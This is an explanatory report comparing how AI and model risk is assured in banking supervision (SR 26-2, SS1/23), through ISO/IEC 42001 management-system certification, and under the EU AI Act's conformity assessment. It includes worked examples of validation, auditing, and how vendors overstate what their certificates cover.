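American regulators published their main guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in April 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to announce the same revision to the national banks it supervises.

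The new guidance keeps effective challenge, inventories, validation and monitoring, but the regulators expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The OCC also withdrew older documents, including its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

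American regulators treat vendors' models much as the PRA does. They accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but still expect the bank to understand the model's design and compare its predictions with outcomes. They are more flexible about timing, and allow a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it if the bank tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers extra controls. SR 26-2 calls for clear responsibilities at each stage of a model's life, but it has no equivalent of the British senior manager who is accountable for the whole framework.

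The two countries differ most over generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The American regulators left both out of SR 26-2 because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance therefore covers a lender's machine-learning credit model but not the chatbot that explains the lender's refusals. In April the regulators planned a formal request for information about banks' use of these systems. The Daily Record (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that by June examiners were already paying closer attention to banks' AI.

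SS1/23 has no such exclusion. The PRA's web page introducing the statement (*SS1/23*, 2023) describes its principles as applying to models that inform business decisions "regardless of technology". According to Addleshaw Goddard, British regulators believe their existing rules already cover AI but accept that firms need more clarity about generative models.

British banks therefore have to validate generative systems without a settled method. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables doubted that traditional validation could continue unchanged, because nobody can fully trace how these systems turn inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. For a chatbot that explains refusals, validators might compare a sample of its explanations with the recorded reasons for each decision, then restrict it to discussing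 those refusals.

### Can employees check their own employer?

Like other internal assessors, a bank's model validators work for a company that profits from a favourable assessment. The bank also decides their salaries and promotions, and they may have to criticise colleagues whose help they will need later.

SS1/23 deals with this mainly by separating validators from the people whose work they check. Validators and developers must have separate reporting lines, so the head of lending cannot decide a validator's bonus. Validators need enough standing to challenge the business, and they need access to the board or its committees if the business ignores them. The bank's control functions also need the authority to restrict a model's use.

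These safeguards protect validators from the lending department better than from the bank as a whole. A board determined to launch a product can overrule its validators, although doing so would leave a record for the PRA to find. The Federal Reserve and the other American regulators put less weight on structure and say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review. A separate team adds little if it merely accepts the developers' tests, and a rigorous reviewer is not much use if the developers' boss can overrule the findings.

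Internal assurance is also mainly for insiders. Each bank compares its practices with SS1/23 at least once a year and reports the results to its board, but it gives them to the PRA only on request. External auditors can see an annual report on the models used for the bank's accounts. A rejected loan applicant sees none of this and has to rely on the regulator.

Some evidence suggests that validators can delay a bank's projects. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said that caution in risk departments might delay AI projects, but disagreed about whether those departments were too cautious. A delay suggests that the business could not simply ignore the validators, though it does not prove that they found real faults. An assessor could get better evidence by asking which models the validators had refused or restricted, then comparing the approval dates with the system's logs. If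 the lending department had used a model for three months before its approval and nobody had recorded an exception, the validators had no power to block it in practice.

Supervisors have found weaknesses in basic record-keeping. The PRA discussed its findings on AI with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). Some banks had a policy of treating every AI model as at least moderately complex, yet their inventories listed AI models as low complexity. This error could lead to lighter validation than the bank's own rules required. The PRA did not publish how many banks had made it.

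The PRA also judged that banks were not monitoring AI models often enough. Their policies generally tied monitoring frequency to a model's risk tier without setting firm numerical limits. Checking every six months may be too infrequent for a model that adjusts itself to new data, because it can drift well beyond what the validators approved. The PRA suggested measurable triggers for revalidation, approved fallback models and, in extreme cases, a "kill switch". The lender in the example could keep its old credit model ready in case the new one failed.

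Senior model-risk managers from ten banks and building societies described similar gaps at a roundtable held the same month by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025). They said experiments with AI had exposed problems in how their firms classified, recorded, monitored and validated models. Oliver Wyman advises banks on such problems, but its account matches the supervisors'.

A year later, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA had found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies. The FCA regulates many firms that SS1/23 does not cover, so these findings may be weak evidence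 about validation in large banks. But the Senior Managers regime extends well beyond those banks, and the unclear accountability suggests that firms can have named senior managers without having settled who answers for a particular AI system.

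## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

A company can show outsiders how it manages AI by hiring a certifier to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system. The certificate covers how the organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, roles, risk process and reviews, but not whether any model is accurate or safe.

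### What a management system is

ISO/IEC (2023) defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply ISO/IEC 42001, whatever its size, so a hospital that buys all its AI could hold a certificate. The clauses follow the same structure as those of ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company already certified to either standard can extend its existing arrangements and combine the audits.

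*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The auditor checks whether the company has a way of meeting its legal obligations, but does not check that it meets each one.

The organisation also sets its own AI objectives. For example, the insurance model discussed earlier sorts household claims into immediate payment or human review, and its vendor might decide to tolerate a gap of ten percentage points between the review rates of customers under 30 and over 60. An auditor could object if that target contradicted the vendor's own policy or risk assessment. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap, so two vendors with very different ideas of fairness could both be certified.

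### What the auditor asks for

For the insurance vendor, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | What the vendor might show | What the auditor might check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | The claims-sorting service, run from the Dublin office | Whether the scope includes the team that retrains the model |
| AI policy | Two pages approved by the chief executive | Whether developers know what it requires of them |
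| Assigned roles | A product manager with power to stop a release | Whether that person sees the test results in time |
| Risk assessment | A ranked list that includes slow payment of valid claims | Whether staff updated it for release 3.1 |
| Impact assessment | Effects on customers who wait for a human review | Whether it considers older customers, and insurers who use reviews to delay payment |
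| Statement of Applicability | Controls adopted and excluded, with reasons | Whether the reasons fit how the vendor works |
| Operating records | Tests and approvals for each release | Whether each approval came before the release |
| Internal audit | A report by someone who does not work on the product | Whether anyone followed up its findings |
| Management review | Minutes of a meeting of senior managers | Whether they saw complaints and unfavourable tests |
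| Corrective action | The file on a fault that delayed 300 claims | Whether the vendor removed the cause or only cleared the backlog |

The same fault can rate differently in the risk assessment and the impact assessment. A week's delay in paying a claim may cost the vendor almost nothing but leave a family without heating. The impact assessment is the formal process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on people and societies. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, it must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse.

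ISO/IEC 42005, a separate standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of an individual AI system. Nobody can be certified against it (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025), so a vendor that advertises itself as "ISO 42005 certified" either misunderstands the standard or wants to mislead its customers.

The Statement of Applicability is probably the most useful of these documents for a buyer. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the compliance firm Konfirmity, covering matters such as data, impact assessment, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. The company first works out which controls its risks require, then checks Annex A for any it has overlooked. It may leave out controls it does not need and add its own, but it must record its reasons. If the insurance vendor excluded the supplier controls on the grounds that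 it built everything itself, and the auditor then found another company's language model in the product, the exclusion would be wrong. The software company SAP publishes its statement, so customers can look for such gaps themselves.

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist that India's accreditation board uses, reproduces the rules for certifiers clause by clause. Auditors must conduct interviews, observe, and review documents and records. They may do more, but the rules do not require them to test any model. Auditors are therefore fairly dependent on the company for most of their evidence, although they can use release logs to check whether people followed the procedure.

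The company may also tell the certifier beforehand that it cannot show confidential material such as source code or raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the company grants access. A company can therefore be certified without showing its code or data to any outsider.

### Two stages and a three-year cycle

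In stage 1, the auditors study the management system's design on paper and judge whether the company is ready for the full audit. The certifier reviews their written report before stage 2 goes ahead. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. They examine only samples, so both the closing meeting and the final report must include a warning that the audit did not cover everything.

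Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a "nonconformity" and grade it major or minor. Having no impact assessment would probably be major, while one undated approval among 20 might be minor. The company must find the cause and propose a remedy. Auditors may point out room for improvement but must not recommend specific solutions, because they could then end up reviewing their own advice (a "self-review threat").

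Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certifier must first verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the certifier cannot verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole system, but it must include the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, changes since the last visit, progress on earlier nonconformities and the way the company refers to its certificate. AWS, Amazon's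 cloud business, announced a certificate covering four named AI services in November 2024 and a first surveillance audit "with no findings" a year later. That is a good result, but it covers less than a full audit with no findings would.

Between visits, the company must promptly tell the certifier about anything that might affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The rules' examples include a new owner, the departure of key staff and a major change to the management system's processes, but not a new model. If the insurance vendor replaced release 3.1 with a different kind of model but used the same approval procedure, it might have nothing to report until the next audit.

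### Who may issue a certificate

ISO and IEC write the standard but leave certification to certification bodies, which national accreditation bodies accredit. In the United States the accreditation body is ANAB. Its *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* lists the requirements for certifiers, including ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI and was published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

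Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs roughly a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent auditing experience. The team as a whole must know machine learning and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. One year with AI is a modest requirement for someone judging how a large developer manages its models. The rules for team leaders are looser still for up to two years after the year of publication, because leaders may count three information security audits in place of three AI ones.

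The rules on independence are stricter than those in New York's hiring law. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under any name. It also may not subcontract the certification audit to another firm, or suggest that a certificate would be quicker, easier or cheaper through a particular consultancy. That last rule targets the kind of referral arrangement that worried accountants about SOC 2, although a compliance software vendor might argue that it is not a consultancy. The usual conflict of interest remains, because the audited company still pays the certifier.

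*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, using the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, then began moving the firm to the final rules. Buyers should note that certifiers issuing certificates in 2024 or early 2025 had not yet been assessed against the published version.

The UK's accreditation service, UKAS, has also moved from developing its scheme to granting accreditation. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that it held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch accreditation body. A single international organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, now sits above the national bodies. It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global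 Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

### Telling an accredited certificate from an unaccredited one

A firm without accreditation can still audit a company and issue a certificate, which may look much like an accredited one. According to Sartoretto, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warned about cheap offers of this kind. Costa competes with the firms making these offers, but he is right that nobody independent has checked their competence.

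The buyer should start with the certificate. The rules for accredited certifiers require it to name the company, its location and the certifier, and to give the standard and its edition, a unique number, the scope and the dates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must also have an authorised signature, the version of the Statement of Applicability, and a notice that the certificate does not authorise the company to label products. A certificate without a scope or a Statement of Applicability is a bad sign.

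An accreditation symbol is helpful but not conclusive, because anyone can copy one and the rules do not require certifiers to print it. The buyer should find the certifier in the accreditation body's own directory and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier accredited for information security needs separate accreditation for AI management. The certifier must also confirm on request whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

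Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, made the first steps of checking its certificate easy. When it announced the certificate in January 2025, it named the certifier, Schellman, and the accreditation body, ANAB, and said the certificate was on its Trust Center website. Public registers may give less information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes the standard and a date but not the certificate's scope. Anthropic also lists the certification on a support page about its commercial products and directs users of its consumer products to a different page. A user of the free version of Claude would have to read the certificate to find out whether the certified management system covers it.

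### An announcement and its certificate

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells AI software for automating office work, has published its announcement and its certificate. The certifier, A-LIGN, granted the certificate on 21 October 2025, and it runs until 21 October 2028. According to A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), the company has a management system "supporting" all its AI-based automation products, including AI agents and features that use other companies' language models. The scope refers to products hosted in cloud accounts that Automation Anywhere manages. A-LIGN adds that the certificate shall "in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified.

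Automation Anywhere's announcement listed nearly the same products but left out the management system that supports them. The company wrote that the certification "covers all AI-based automation software products" and the services it provides to customers. A reader could easily conclude that A-LIGN had examined and approved the products. The announcement also omitted the hosting condition, so a customer that runs the software on its own servers might wrongly assume that the certificate applies there. The company could accurately have written that A-LIGN had certified its system for managing AI in its cloud-hosted products.

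Other companies have gone further. Jitterbit (2025), which sells software for connecting business systems, announced that its Harmony platform had "achieved" the certification, in a press release that carries an A-LIGN badge. Salesforce claimed "ISO 42001 accreditation for Agentforce, Einstein (AI Platform) and Slack AI", which confuses accreditation with certification and an organisation with its products. Workday (2025), which sells staff-management software, also wrote of "accreditation". Using the wrong word suggests that nobody who understood the certificate had checked the press release, though it does not make the certificate invalid. Anaplan, a business-planning software company, correctly told customers that the certificate, like an information security certificate, concerns the organisation behind the AI and not a single piece of software.

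Certifiers can stop this. They must have enforceable agreements that forbid clients from suggesting that a certificate applies to a product, and they may review a client's website and promotional material. A-LIGN promises in its certificate to act on misleading use. But a certifier has little commercial reason to embarrass a paying client, and some exaggerate in their own advertising. In *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance*, DEKRA promises to help customers "demonstrate safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which is more than an audit of their management can show.

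For the same reason, a certificate does little to substantiate most advertising claims about AI. It supports the statement that a certifier has approved a company's management system. It would have given Workado no basis for advertising 98% accuracy, even if Workado had followed every procedure in the standard.

### Uptake and effects on practice

Few companies seem to have been certified by the end of 2025. Automation Anywhere said that November that it was among the first 100 in the world, nearly two years after the standard came out, but this was its own count and it had a reason to prefer a low one. Anaplan lists AWS, Microsoft, Anthropic, Snowflake and ServiceNow among the certified companies, and calls the list short compared with the number of companies selling AI. Certifiers have shown more interest. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI, the American standards institute,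 later counted 15 certifiers that had applied. BSI, which sells certification, said in 2026 that demand was growing rapidly. In August 2026, *LAAF* (2026) still described the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification had begun only in 2024 and 2025.

There is even less evidence about whether certification changes what companies do. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research that links the standard with better ethical governance and greater readiness for digital change. These benefit the organisation, but a user would care more about whether its systems made fewer harmful mistakes. Sartoretto reports that Canadian organisations preparing for certification were listing their AI systems and clarifying who owned them. These changes are useful, since a company can hardly manage AI systems it hasn't listed, but the report comes from the body that runs the accreditation programme.

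Certification may also mostly recognise companies that were already well run. Automation Anywhere's chief AI officer, Adi Kuruganti, described the standard as a framework for "the practices we've built over years". If that is typical, certified companies could have fewer incidents than others even if certification prevented none. A better study would follow similar companies from before certification, including some that never applied, and compare how often their systems failed. The companies would also need to record failures in the same way, which is difficult because a newly certified company may find more faults by looking harder.

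### Should assessors certify the process or the product?

The main argument for certifying processes is that models change more often than certificates are renewed. A test report covers one release, and some systems continue learning while in use. A procedure for testing every release still applies after the model changes. For a company with hundreds of models, auditing one procedure is also cheaper than having outsiders test each model.

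The main objection is that a good process can still produce a bad product. Suppose a vendor releases 20 versions a year, or 60 over a certificate's three-year life, and one version in ten has a serious fault. If the vendor's tests catch 90% of the faulty versions, each release has a 1% chance of being faulty and getting through. Over the three years, an average of 0.6 faulty versions would reach customers, compared with six without the tests, but the chance that at least one gets through would still be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

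If the tests caught only half the faulty versions, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Both vendors might follow a written test procedure every time and keep good records, and a buyer could not tell their certificates apart. A capable auditor might notice that the second vendor's tests were weak, since the audit is supposed to consider whether the management system is effective. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum detection rate, and as *CORTEX* notes, it has neither a technical classification of AI failures nor a way to score an individual system's risk.

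The Standards Council of Canada came to a similar conclusion in a trial before the standard was published. The trial combined audits of organisations with reviews of their AI products to see how management controls connected to evidence about the products. Sartoretto reports that the Council found ISO/IEC 42001 "intentionally general" and recommended adding testable criteria and sampling rules where the risk is higher, as certifiers already do for food safety. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, includes tests of the agents. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a company that wants to put a mark of conformity on its AI product needs a separate product certification, although the product certifier can reuse the management audit. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not one of the harmonised European standards intended to help companies show that they meet the EU's AI Act.

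An insurer considering the claims-sorting model should therefore ask for the certificate and the Statement of Applicability, then for test results on the release it would run. If the vendor has the certificate but cannot produce the results, the insurer also has some reason to doubt the vendor's process.

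## Showing that a product meets the law: the EU AI Act

A buyer who has seen a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still knows little about the vendor's product. The EU's main law on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), regulates the product itself. Before putting a "high-risk" system on the European market, a company must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses, the company does this itself, with no outside check before the sale. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

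### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Suppose a company in Toronto sells software that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A Belgian supermarket chain buys the software and interviews the applicants with the highest scores. Under the Act, the Toronto company is the "provider" and the chain is the "deployer".

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk. One is employment, which includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. But a system in these areas that profiles people is always high-risk. Scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling, so the Toronto vendor cannot use the exemption.

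Employers in New York can decide privately that the city's hiring law does not cover them, but in the EU, a provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before the sale and register the system in a public database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps both duties but no longer requires the provider to publish a summary of its reasons. An applicant who looks up an exempt system can still see which of the Act's conditions for exemption the provider relies on, but not its reasoning. Authorities can ask for the full assessment.

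### What the vendor has to prepare

The vendor needs a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. This process must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from normal use and foreseeable misuse. A CV tool might give lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, many of whom were on parental leave. Recruiters might misuse it by never opening a CV that scores below 50. The vendor has to reduce these risks, through design changes where possible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

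The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place where customers will use the system, so a model trained on Canadian CVs may need Belgian ones in Dutch and French. The vendor must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. It may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or disability, for this purpose if other data would not be enough, but it must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the supermarket chain could check its own results. Applicants do not have to disclose such data, though, so European auditors could face the same gaps as New York's auditors did.

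The Act requires the vendor to choose its measures and thresholds before it tests the system, but doesn't prescribe them. Suppose the vendor decides that the tool's shortlisting rate for qualified applicants over 50 may be at most five percentage points below the rate for younger ones. It tests the tool on the CVs of 800 applicants whom experienced recruiters have judged qualified, half from each age group. The tool shortlists 280 of the 400 younger applicants (70%) and 256 of the 400 older ones (64%), so it fails. If the vendor had set the limit at ten points, the tool would have passed. The sample is also too small to show whether the true gap exceeds five points. The 95% margin on the six-point gap is about 6.5 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 12 points.

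The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but again sets no figures. The vendor has to state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use, so "98% accurate" alone would not be enough.

The tool must record events automatically while it runs. The vendor and the chain must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. The logs may therefore be gone if an applicant who is turned down in January complains in September.

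The vendor must also design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, override its scores and stop it. If the recruiters' screen shows only the 20 highest-scoring applicants out of 600, they can reject poor candidates among those 20 but won't see good ones the tool scored too low. Also showing them a random selection of low-scoring CVs would give them some chance of noticing wrongful rejections.

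All this work goes into the technical documentation. Annex IV sets its minimum contents, which include:

- the system's purpose, version and instructions for use;
- its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, including assumptions about the people it will assess;
- where the data came from, and how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the tests for accuracy, robustness and discriminatory effects, with logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
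- the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups of people;
- the risk management process and the measures for human oversight;
- the standards the vendor applied and its plan for monitoring the system after sale.

The documentation must be ready before the system goes on the market, and the vendor must keep it for ten years afterwards. The signed test reports would be especially useful to an assessor, because they identify the people who can explain a result. But the documentation is not public, so the supermarket chain is entitled only to the instructions for use and has to negotiate contract terms to get anything more.

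Many vendors of CV tools build on another company's language model and cannot document it themselves. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the model's supplier will provide. The Omnibus made companies that breach this duty liable to a fine. A vendor that merely repeats its supplier's accuracy figures, as Workado did with the students' model, would struggle to complete the documentation's sections on data and testing.

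Finally, the vendor needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The system resembles the one in ISO/IEC 42001, but it is meant to meet the Act's requirements, so the vendor has less freedom to set its own objectives.

### Internal control and notified bodies

The Act has two main procedures for checking that a system meets the requirements. Under internal control, the provider does the checking. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists only three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system also complies, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. Annex VI does not require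 the checker to be independent of the developers. The Toronto vendor could therefore let its lead developer check the system, whereas a British bank must keep the people who validate a credit model separate from those who built it.

The other procedure relies on a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can have full access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable duty. When everything else has proved insufficient, the notified body can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters.

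The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider must also report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body audits the provider periodically. The notified body can still be lenient, since the provider chooses it and pays its fees. Providers must declare that they have not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several at once and choose the most lenient.

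The type of system determines the procedure, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out:

| Type of system | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people by their faces at a distance, recognising emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | The provider |
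| AI in products that have their own EU safety laws | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, which is often a notified body |

Seven of the eight areas in Annex III rely on self-assessment. Nobody knows how many systems each area will contain, but those seven include most of the decisions people are likely to worry about, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a university place. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider that applies the right standards can also avoid using a notified body. Manufacturers of some products can do the same if the law covering the product allows it and they have applied standards that cover all the AI requirements.

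The Toronto vendor has to use internal control. It can hire an outside firm to check its work, but it cannot get a notified body's certificate under the Act, because no such certificate exists for hiring tools. A vendor that advertises a CV-screening tool as "EU AI Act certified" is therefore making a false claim or using "certified" to mean something else, perhaps certification under a private scheme.

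### The declaration, the CE mark and the public register

Once the provider is satisfied that the system conforms to the Act, it draws up an EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the declaration must identify the system and the provider, and state that the system conforms to the Act and that the provider is solely responsible for issuing the declaration. It must also list the standards the provider used and name the notified body, if there was one. Someone must sign it and give their name, their function and whom they are signing for. The provider then puts the CE mark on the system. For software, this can be a digital mark in the interface.

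A CE mark is the provider's declaration that the product complies with EU law. It does not mean that a public authority has approved the product, as many buyers assume. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. If there is no number, the provider did its own assessment.

Before the sale, the vendor must also register itself and the tool in the EU's database for high-risk systems. For hiring tools, the public entry includes the intended purpose, a basic description of how the system works, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. A rejected applicant could therefore find out who signed the declaration, which is impossible with most of the claims considered so far. The applicant would not see the test reports and could compare the declared accuracy only with the vendor's own instructions.

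### Duties after the sale

The vendor has to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life, following the monitoring plan in the technical documentation. It also has to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Under the Act, these include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, even if no one is hurt. If the supermarket chain discovered that the tool was systematically rejecting women, the vendor would probably have to report it.

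A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The vendor could document a plan to retrain the tool monthly on new CVs, and would then not have to reassess it each month. This is practical for software, but a vendor might describe its planned changes so broadly that almost nothing would trigger a reassessment. An inspector should check that the description sets limits, such as the largest permitted drop in accuracy for any age group.

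### Who is accountable for what

A vendor's internal accountability starts with its quality management system. The system must include a framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every part of it, according to the text published by the law firm activeMind.legal. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, devotes about seven pages to this framework and one to documentation. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft European standard on quality management gave responsibility to top management and called for defined roles throughout the organisation. A useful framework would name the person who can stop a release, and the logs should show whether anyone has ever stopped one.

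An employee who signs the declaration on a company's behalf does not face a fine under the Act, because its fines apply to providers, deployers and other "operators". The Act also does not specify how senior the signatory must be. National law may punish someone who knowingly signs a false statement. By contrast, Workado's compliance reports need a signature under penalty of perjury, and a British regulator can fine a bank's senior manager personally. The EU declaration mainly makes the vendor responsible for the tool's compliance, and the vendor cannot later shift that responsibility to a consultant.

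Because the vendor is in Canada, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. The representative has to verify that the declaration and the technical documentation exist and that the vendor carried out the right assessment, then keep copies for the authorities for ten years. It does not have to repeat the tests. If it believes the vendor is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the authorities why. The representative can be fined, which gives it a reason to read the documents it keeps.

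The supermarket chain has duties too. It must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which rules out a trainee who may not overrule the score. The chain must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. If the chain puts its own brand on the tool or substantially modifies it, the chain becomes the provider and takes on the vendor's duties. The original vendor must then cooperate, for instance by disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

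Breaching most of these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this concession to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

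### Where things stand in December 2026

In December 2026 the Toronto vendor does not yet have to do any of this. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission's separate enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

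A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last, but the vendor is the first to judge whether an update is significant. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

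The harmonised standards for the AI Act are well behind schedule. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary (the "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

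Only one of the standards is finished: EN 18286, formerly the draft prEN 18286, which covers the quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. By following EN 18286, the Toronto vendor gains a presumption that its quality management system complies with Article 17, but no presumption that its data are representative, that its tool is accurate or that recruiters can oversee it. The other standards were still in development in October, so the vendor would have to devise and justify its own methods for meeting those requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap because, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office considered it not fully aligned with the Act.

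Even BSI, the British standards body and one of the publishers of EN 18286, misstated the standard's legal effect. In *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), published on 23 July, BSI told customers that EN 18286 provided "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The presumption did not yet apply, because it depends on the standard's citation in the Official Journal, which CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) described as still to come. The standard became applicable for this purpose on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI also left out that the presumption covers only quality management. A vendor that copied BSI's wording into its own brochure would have repeated both mistakes.

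Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these standards are developed. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. Her request matters because the standards will probably settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as how a provider should test for bias. If only companies that sell AI can afford to attend the meetings, they may write the criteria for their own assessments.

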